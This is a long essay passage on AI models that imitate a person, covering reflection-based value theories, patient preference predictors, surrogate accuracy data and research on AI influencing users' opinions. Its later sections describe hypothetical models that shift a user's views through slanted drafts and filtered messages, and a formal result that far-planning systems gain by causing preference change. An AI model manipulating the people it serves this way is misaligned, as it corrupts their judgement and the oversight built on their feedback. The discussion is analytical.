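Forecasts matter more when the later self must live with the result. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting what a patient now wants for a future illness from predicting what the future patient will want. A model may predict the first well and still misjudge the second. If the donor considers pledging her house to the mission in 2026, the model should warn her that she may regret it and suggest annual gifts that she can stop. It can do this without claiming that her future self is right.

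### What she would want on reflection

One could instead argue that the donor's values should be those she would hold if she knew more and reasoned better, and that neither the believer nor the sceptic has authority just because she came earlier or later. Philosophers have developed this idea into ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person is what an improved version of that person would want for her.

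Peter Railton's 1986 paper *Moral Realism* gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The theory is based on what the informed Lonnie would want for someone in the actual Lonnie's position, rather than what he would drink himself, because the informed Lonnie isn't ill.

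This works well for parts of the donor's decision. If she thinks the mission runs a school that in fact closed two years ago, her model should tell her so and predict that she will redirect the money. But full information would also include whether God exists. A model that simulates the fully informed donor has to assume an answer, and it will probably use whichever one its training data or developer favours. Asking for her informed view seems neutral, but the model's assumption would settle the question on which she changed her mind.

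Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* applied a similar idea to advanced AI. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. The essay proposes that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, but only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky intended this for humanity as a whole, but a person model could attempt the same extrapolation for one person.

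Reflection may not lead to a single answer. The simulated donor might interpret everything as a believer if she reads the theologians first, but never recover her faith if she starts with reports of children dying at the clinic. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where someone's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself. Under the proposal, the model acts only where the different paths agree. A malaria ward in a church hospital might satisfy nearly all the donor's possible conclusions. But if those conclusions don't overlap, the theory doesn't determine where the $10,000 should go, even though the money still has to be given.

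The adviser's capacities and perspective may also differ greatly from those of the person she advises. In a 1995 paper on full-information accounts of a person's good, Connie Rosati questioned why someone should accept the authority of an idealised self so unlike her. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a single adviser may be unable to appreciate every life she has to compare. For example, the donor at 45 may have valued a faith that she had never seriously doubted. An adviser who has experienced years of doubt can remember that faith, but perhaps can't fully appreciate what it was like to hold it.

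Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. For a person model, a short distance is probably the best practical test. If the model reports that the school has closed, the donor can check this and agree at once. But if it predicts that she would give everything to an animal charity after a thousand years of thought, she has little reason to treat this as her own wish.

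### Drift inside a long reflection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the idea of reflection more exact in a 2012 blog post, *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*. He proposed defining someone's values as the output of an imaginary process. The process starts with a mathematical description of that person's mind, then puts the simulated person in a safe environment with an extremely powerful computer and lets her think for as long as she needs. She then produces a utility function, which assigns a score to each way the world might go. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI system treats the result as an unknown quantity, like a distant digit of pi, and acts on its best estimate.

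The proposal doesn't require anyone to solve ethics first, and it lets the person use tools that no living person has. But the donor's values can drift during the simulation, and even a small yearly risk of this becomes large if the simulation runs long enough. Suppose that in each simulated year she has a 1% chance of a lasting shift in values that she would have rejected at the start, caused by loneliness, boredom or one clever but bad argument. Her chance of avoiding every such shift is 0.99^100, or about 37%, over a century, and about one in 23,000 over a thousand years. The 1% is invented, and she might notice and reverse some of the shifts.

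Drift in Christiano's simulated donor is worse in one respect than drift in a deployed model, because nothing outside the simulation can show that she went wrong. An operator can compare a deployed model with the donor while she is alive, but Christiano's proposal defines her values as whatever the simulated donor finally concludes. If the simulated donor came to love cruelty in year 600, this would count as a discovery about what the donor values.

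The simulated donor could reduce the risk by consulting earlier copies of herself, as Finnveden and colleagues suggested for institutions, but an earlier copy may reject a good conclusion just because it is unfamiliar. Reflecting for less time limits both the drift and what she can learn, and someone has to choose how long she reflects.

The proposal also assumes an accurate simulation of her mind. Today's language models can lose an assigned character within one long dialogue. If an operator asked the donor's model to reflect for a million words, its conclusion might depend more on the underlying model's default character than on hers.

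A model may not be able to reflect for the donor at all. Lang reports an objection by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who argues that people's values don't form a consistent system from which a model could extrapolate. On Queloz's view, a personalised model tries to predict what the person has to decide. The donor may have no hidden answer about God for a model to compute, and may partly settle the question by how she chooses to live. The model can still show her an argument she hasn't considered, or point out that two of her gifts work against each other. But while she can answer, it should use reflection to advise her and leave the decision to her.

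### Predicting for patients who cannot decide

Doctors often face patients who are unconscious or confused and have left no instructions. In many countries they ask a relative or other surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better prediction can help answer the question, but it can't settle the moral claim.

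People are often wrong about each other's wishes. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies in which patients answered questions about imagined illnesses and surrogates predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint.

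Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a selection of easier cases, the rule predicted patients' wishes as accurately as the surrogates did.

| Who or what made the prediction | Test | Correct or matching answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
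| Surrogates | 16 studies together | 68% |
| Surrogates | The easier cases | 78.4% |
| The 1% rule | The same easier cases | 78.5% |
| Surrogates | Studies involving cognitive impairment | Median of 71% |
| Surrogates | Four stroke scenarios | 76.5% |
| Machine-learning models | Resuscitation wishes of Swiss adults | Up to 70.6% |

The median of 71% comes from *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, where individual results ranged from 33% to 100%. The tests used different questions, so comparing the rows doesn't show which method is better.

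High agreement between surrogates and patients can also be mostly due to chance. In one of the stroke scenarios in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates and patients agreed 96% of the time on whether to use a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of each group wanted the drug, so independent answers would match 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. The study's measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.18 in this scenario and slightly below zero in another. This helps explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* can describe surrogates as no better than chance. Surrogates do better than a coin toss, but perhaps not much better than someone who knows only what most people want.

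Evidence is mixed on whether talking in advance helps people report each other's wishes accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that couples' advance planning did not significantly predict their accuracy. A 1994 study, however, linked earlier discussion with markedly higher accuracy.

### The personalised predictor and its critics

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would infer a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons. In 2024 Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writing, medical records and other data. They intend it to advise surrogates and doctors, who would still make the decision.

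The closest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

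This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn one person's values from her letters. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so beating them doesn't by itself show that personal information helped. Like the survey predictions, the 70.6% score also needs to be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised version in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024). They argued that a language model can't understand the personal reasoning behind someone's preferences and might fall back on views common in its general training data. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives can respect that a grandfather would refuse treatment without understanding why. They regard falling back on common views as a technical problem that testing can measure. Evidence on person models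 suggests that the problem is serious, since the models' answers often resemble those of people in general.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that if the patient has said something relevant, doctors and relatives should read it directly, because fine-tuning discards when she said it, to whom, and whether she was joking. It also argues that if she hasn't, the predictor will still answer in her style but has to get the content from other people's data. Marchegiani proposes a retriever that searches the patient's records and shows her own words with their dates and context.

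The retriever is the safer tool when a clear statement exists. The dilemma is less convincing for the many patients who left only hints. Suppose the donor never mentioned ventilators but often wrote that she feared being dependent and wanted to see her grandchildren grow up. A retriever could display thirty such remarks, but a relative would still have to work out what they imply. Relatives often get this wrong, so a model that combined the hints might do better, though only a test can show this. The model should present the remarks along with its prediction.

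Builders also have to choose what to predict. In response to the philosopher Ben Schwan, Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should find the treatment most consistent with the patient's deeper values, even if she would actually have chosen something else. For example, if an unconscious patient wanted to recover and had refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, she should get the injection. This is a modest version of the reflection standard, and it seems right in this case. Applying it to religious beliefs would be dangerous, because a builder who thinks faith is irrational could dismiss a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood in the same way.

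It also makes the tests harder to interpret. They compare the model's prediction with what people say they would choose, so a model that copied a person's fear of needles would score higher than one that correctly discounted it. Testers could reduce this problem by asking people to review their choices after a discussion and recording which ones they stand by.

Surrogates mostly like the idea of a predictor but want to keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Many thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. More accurate predictions may therefore change fewer decisions than the predictors' builders expect.

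### Questions the dead never answered

Suppose the donor dies in 2034 without becoming demented, and leaves a charitable fund that her model helps to manage. The last values she held while competent favour the clinic, so an operator who restored the model's devout 2026 version would be overruling her. In 2040 the clinic begins to release genetically modified mosquitoes, which could wipe out the local species that spreads malaria. She never wrote about this. She wrote in some of her old letters that people should look after creation and not remake it, and in her few later ones that nothing matters more than saving children's lives.

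Dworkin's argument gives the model no authority to answer for the donor. He thinks precedent autonomy requires an actual decision about the circumstances that have arisen. A choice that merely fits someone's character doesn't qualify, because autonomy lets a person make her own life rather than have others make the most consistent one for her. A model that works out the donor's view of altered mosquitoes would be choosing for her in this way, however well it imitates her. Dworkin allows that such guesses can help to show what is in a living patient's best interests, but the donor is dead, so nobody can use them to improve her care.

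In replying to their critics, however, Earp and colleagues argue that we should compare an uncertain prediction with the available alternatives, not with certainty. If the model gives no answer, the trustees will still have to decide whether to keep paying the clinic, and they may use their own opinions. Even following her instruction to "support malaria treatment" requires some interpretation, because altering mosquitoes prevents malaria but doesn't treat anyone. A model that refused every question she hadn't foreseen would soon be unable to carry out the instructions she left.

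These arguments apply to different kinds of questions. A journalist who asks for a dead woman's opinion of genetic engineering doesn't need an answer, so the model should only quote her letters, with their dates. The fund's trustees have to decide whether to spend or keep its money, so the model can give them an estimate of her view. It should write "her letters suggest" rather than "I support", because she never formed a view on the question. If several models trained on the same letters disagree, or if the answer depends on how much weight her devout years are given, the trustees should treat the question as one she left open.

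She could have made their decision easier by also naming someone to decide what to do if the charity changed, and by saying whether that person should try to follow her old views or use their own judgement. This would not settle whether the law gives that person authority, or whether a replica should keep developing after her death. But a person she chose can talk to the clinic, consider the mosquitoes and take responsibility for the answer without having to present it as hers.

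## When the model influences the person

If the donor's model had helped change her values, her new instruction to pay the malaria clinic would be weaker evidence of them. The biologist has the same problem because her model drafts her letters and, in Gwern's proposal, also screens every message she receives for scams and propaganda and picks the questions she answers.

Suppose she narrowly supports closing the cod fishery, but her model predicts that she opposes it. Over a year it drafts forty letters that raise doubts about closures. She corrects the first few and lets the milder ones pass. The model also ranks trawler owners' messages above those from conservation groups, so she reads more from the owners. When it finally prompts her for her view, she says she opposes the closure. The model's measured fidelity has improved, but only because her view changed to match its prediction.

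Asking people about their preferences can change their answers. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, a forum post, gives the example of a person and an AI system making dinner together. A remark about how healthy or popular a dish is could change what the person wants while the system is trying to learn it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people deliberately, so that the preferences they state fit the form a learning system assumes. This may help people express themselves consistently, but it also makes the learner look more accurate without improving it.

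### Preferences that the system can change

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts in steps is a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state of the world. The rule for calculating the reward never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to people whose preferences change. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change it:

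T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state of the world, *s*, and the next state of the person, θ, given their current states and the system's action, *a*. The reward R_θ is the value that someone in state θ puts on a step. The biologist may judge the same letter differently in March and in May, so a designer has to decide which θ to use for the reward.

Suppose her model picks one kind of news digest to send her for two months. She starts out doubtful about closures. An even-handed digest leaves her doubtful, a slanted one makes her lean towards closures after the first month, and a one-sided one fully converts her. Her views don't change after that.

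| Digest | Monthly rating by her initial views | Monthly rating by the views it leaves her with | Total by initial views | Total by her views at each moment | Total by final views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handed | 6 | 6 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Slanted | 4 | 9 | 8 | **13** | 18 |
| One-sided | −5 | 10 | −10 | 5 | **20** |

The fourth column uses her initial views to evaluate both months. The fifth uses her initial views for the first month and her new views for the second, and the last uses her final views for both. A different digest is best under each standard, although the ratings are the same.

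Carroll and colleagues get a similar result from an example they adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. If an AI assistant is judged by his initial preferences, it should keep pushing him to write. If it is judged by his preferences at each moment, it should leave him alone. If it is judged by his final preferences, it should push him until the last step and then stop.

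The problem gets worse over longer periods. Judged by her views at each moment, the slanted digest wins over two months, but the one-sided digest wins by 95 to 94 over eleven months because her dislike of the first month matters less over the longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the person's average rating after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change.

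This weakens a remedy for flattery, which was to reward the model for predicting answers the biologist gives before she sees its prediction. If training adds up those rewards over many months, the model can also gain by making her more predictable. Scoring each prediction separately removes most of that incentive, but a system with such a short horizon ignores later effects. It will choose clickbait, for example, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later.

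### Five other standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. The other five try to limit influence in different ways.

| Standard | How it would judge the biologist's model | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural change | By the views she would have had without the model | The model can't help her improve on those views, and some harmful influence can still score well |
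| No influence allowed | By her views at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the model | It may leave the model almost nothing to do |
| One step at a time | By her current views, ignoring later effects | It permits clickbait and rules out planning |
| Privileged views | By one set of views that somebody selects, such as her informed ones | Somebody has to select them |
| Unanimous improvement | It must do at least as well as inaction by every set of views she could come to hold | Inaction is often the only option that passes |

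If the even-handed digest counts as inaction, only it passes the last test, because the doubtful biologist would rate the other two lower.

The paper concludes that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. There may be no definitive answer, it concludes, to what a system should optimise when preferences change. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

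Their most persuasive argument concerns two stories with identical numbers. In one, an AI system shows Bob conspiracy theories he didn't want to see, and once he believes them, he wants more. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired, and once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would object only to the first, but a formula that uses only the numbers can't distinguish between them. The biologist's slanted digest could likewise be propaganda or overdue training in survey statistics.

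Later work addresses this problem but doesn't remove it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) agrees that alignment has no definite target until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences count, and it includes the way preferences change in the target. A designer might then aim for a model that lets surveys, but not repetition, change the biologist's mind. This makes the moral judgement explicit, but someone still has to make it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises using preferences as the target at all. A rule against hiding evidence from the biologist, for example, would stay the same however her preferences changed.

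### How far AI text moves opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed what they wrote and shifted their answers to a survey afterwards.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, and reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

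The second experiment, with 1,097 people and four political topics, comes closer to measuring drift in a person, because the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Participants with the biased assistant moved away from their earlier positions, while the control group did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

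The researchers had deliberately biased the assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they measured only short-term effects. A model of the biologist would usually be biased only by accident, but she would use it for years. Nobody knows whether the shifts would fade between letters or add up.

Warnings made conversations with a model somewhat less persuasive in one experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. The conversations reduced misconceptions in every group, but the reduction was 28% smaller among participants who were told that the model was biased against their party. The model was moving people towards the truth, so the warning did some harm. If the biologist learned to distrust her model in general,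 she might also dismiss it when it was right about a survey.

Detailed information about her may not make a model much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The greater risk is probably that so much of what she reads and writes passes through the model.

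The biologist's approval of a draft offers limited protection against her model's influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. Suppose she accepts four arguments for a closure and four against, and her model drafts a letter that includes only the four against. She could sign it because she agrees with every sentence, even though the letter misrepresents her views.

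People also approve drafts easily. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model wrote paragraphs for them. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly very lightly. The rate stayed below 30% even when the model received only a rating from 0 to 100 and had to supply all the reasons itself.

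### Meeting a model of oneself

Advice from a model of oneself may be especially easy to accept. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) built mental-health chatbots that imitated their users. Many participants felt that their chatbot's recommendations closely matched their own behaviour, which made them more receptive to them. One described the advice as "that extra push I need to make decisions". Measured gains in motivation and acceptance were not statistically significant, so the evidence is mainly what participants said.

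*Reactive Writers* suggests that such influence could occur when writers adapt an assistant's text to their own tone and experience, because they also take on its framing. A person model already writes in the biologist's tone, so the biologist has less reason to notice the framing.

*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had people talk for about seven minutes with an aged version of themselves, through text, a voice or an animated avatar, and measured persuasion, among other outcomes. Such a system could make its own forecasts come true. If a model predicts that the biologist will support closures by 2045, and then talks to her as her 2045 self, she may come to support them partly because of the conversation.

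### Keeping her approval independent

The biologist could spend a month without the model before she reviews it. This would keep it from influencing her further, but might not undo the influence it has already had. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested people on a simulated medical task and found that those who had worked with biased AI recommendations made the same kind of errors as the AI when they later worked alone.

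She could also write down her view before she sees a draft. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Writing first protects the first answer better than later ones. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy before they saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed, compared with 0.3% where it agreed, and working with the system increased their own bias. The most useful record of the biologist's views therefore dates from before she began using the model.

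Other people could write the review questions so that the model no longer controls the topics and wording. A trawler owner and a conservationist might each write half, since a single author could also be biased. But the woman answering the questions would still have spent a year reading the model's digests, which may already have influenced her views.

A snapshot taken before the person first uses the model can show whether she or the model changed. Suppose she answers a set of questions twice before that first use, and the tester keeps the 80 on which she gave the same answer both times. Otherwise, some early disagreements with the model would come from her slips and disappear when she returned to her usual answer. The model agrees with her on 60 of the 80 at first and on 66 a year later, which looks like progress.

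| At release | What happened in a year | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They disagreed (20) | She adopted the model's answer | 10 |
| | The model adopted her answer | 2 |
| | Neither changed | 8 |
| They agreed (60) | She changed her answer and the model did not | 6 |
| | Neither changed | 54 |

She and the model converged mostly because she changed her positions. She adopted the model's position on half the questions where they had disagreed, but abandoned their shared position on only a tenth of the questions where they had agreed.

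This still doesn't prove that the model caused the change, because a new survey could have persuaded her of what the model already predicted. A better test would be to keep the model away from a randomly chosen half of her topics, so that she read and wrote about them unaided. If she moved towards the model's original answers mainly on the topics it handled, the model probably influenced her. The topics would have to be fairly separate, since a changed opinion about cod may affect her opinion about herring. If the model did influence her, resetting it wouldn't restore her earlier views. She would have to look at the arguments again, including the ones the model left out.

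Finally, she could state in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. She might allow the model to show her surveys that contradict her, but forbid it to repeat an argument she has rejected or to hide messages because of the opinions they express. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework can't represent such wishes directly. They suggest extending it so that a person's preferences can also cover changes from one set of preferences to another.

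The biologist can't foresee every form of influence her statement should cover, and the model might lead her to relax the rules. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it enforces Alice's earlier preference over her current one. The biologist's statement would be easier to defend than Alice's instruction because it restricts how the model may influence her and leaves her free to reach any conclusion. She should be able to change the statement, but the model shouldn't draft the change or advise her on it.

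### Guidance that comes from her

Under Gwern's rule of mental sovereignty, a guardian angel should not manipulate, control or guide its principal "in any way which does not derive from the principal themselves". Under another of Gwern's rules, self-actualisation, the model should help her develop her ideals, morals and personality. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), which draws on interviews about self-clone chatbots, similarly recommends a supportive role model based on the user's values and goals over a perfect replica, but warns that a clone that differs too much from the user stops being believable.

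The two rules are compatible when the biologist asks for something specific. If she writes that she wants to criticise the ministry more openly, and the model points out where a draft avoids doing so, the guidance comes from her. But if she asks only to become a better scientist, the model has to decide what "better" means. It could rely on its own picture of her values, but then almost any guidance can be said to derive from her, even if it rests on values she picked up from the model. If it relies instead on whether she is glad afterwards, it is judging by her final views, the standard that favoured the one-sided digest. Gwern makes her the only judge of the model's fidelity, so nobody else is there to notice if the model has changed her values.

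The rule is easier to apply if the operator checks where the model's guidance came from. The operator could require the model to trace any sustained encouragement to an entry in Gwern's append-only log that the biologist wrote before the model first raised the subject. The log would have to record who raised each subject, since many of her entries will be answers to the model's questions. Under this test, the model could hold her to her stated wish to speak more openly. It could still show her an unfamiliar argument for closures, but it couldn't keep pressing the argument just because it predicts she will eventually be grateful.
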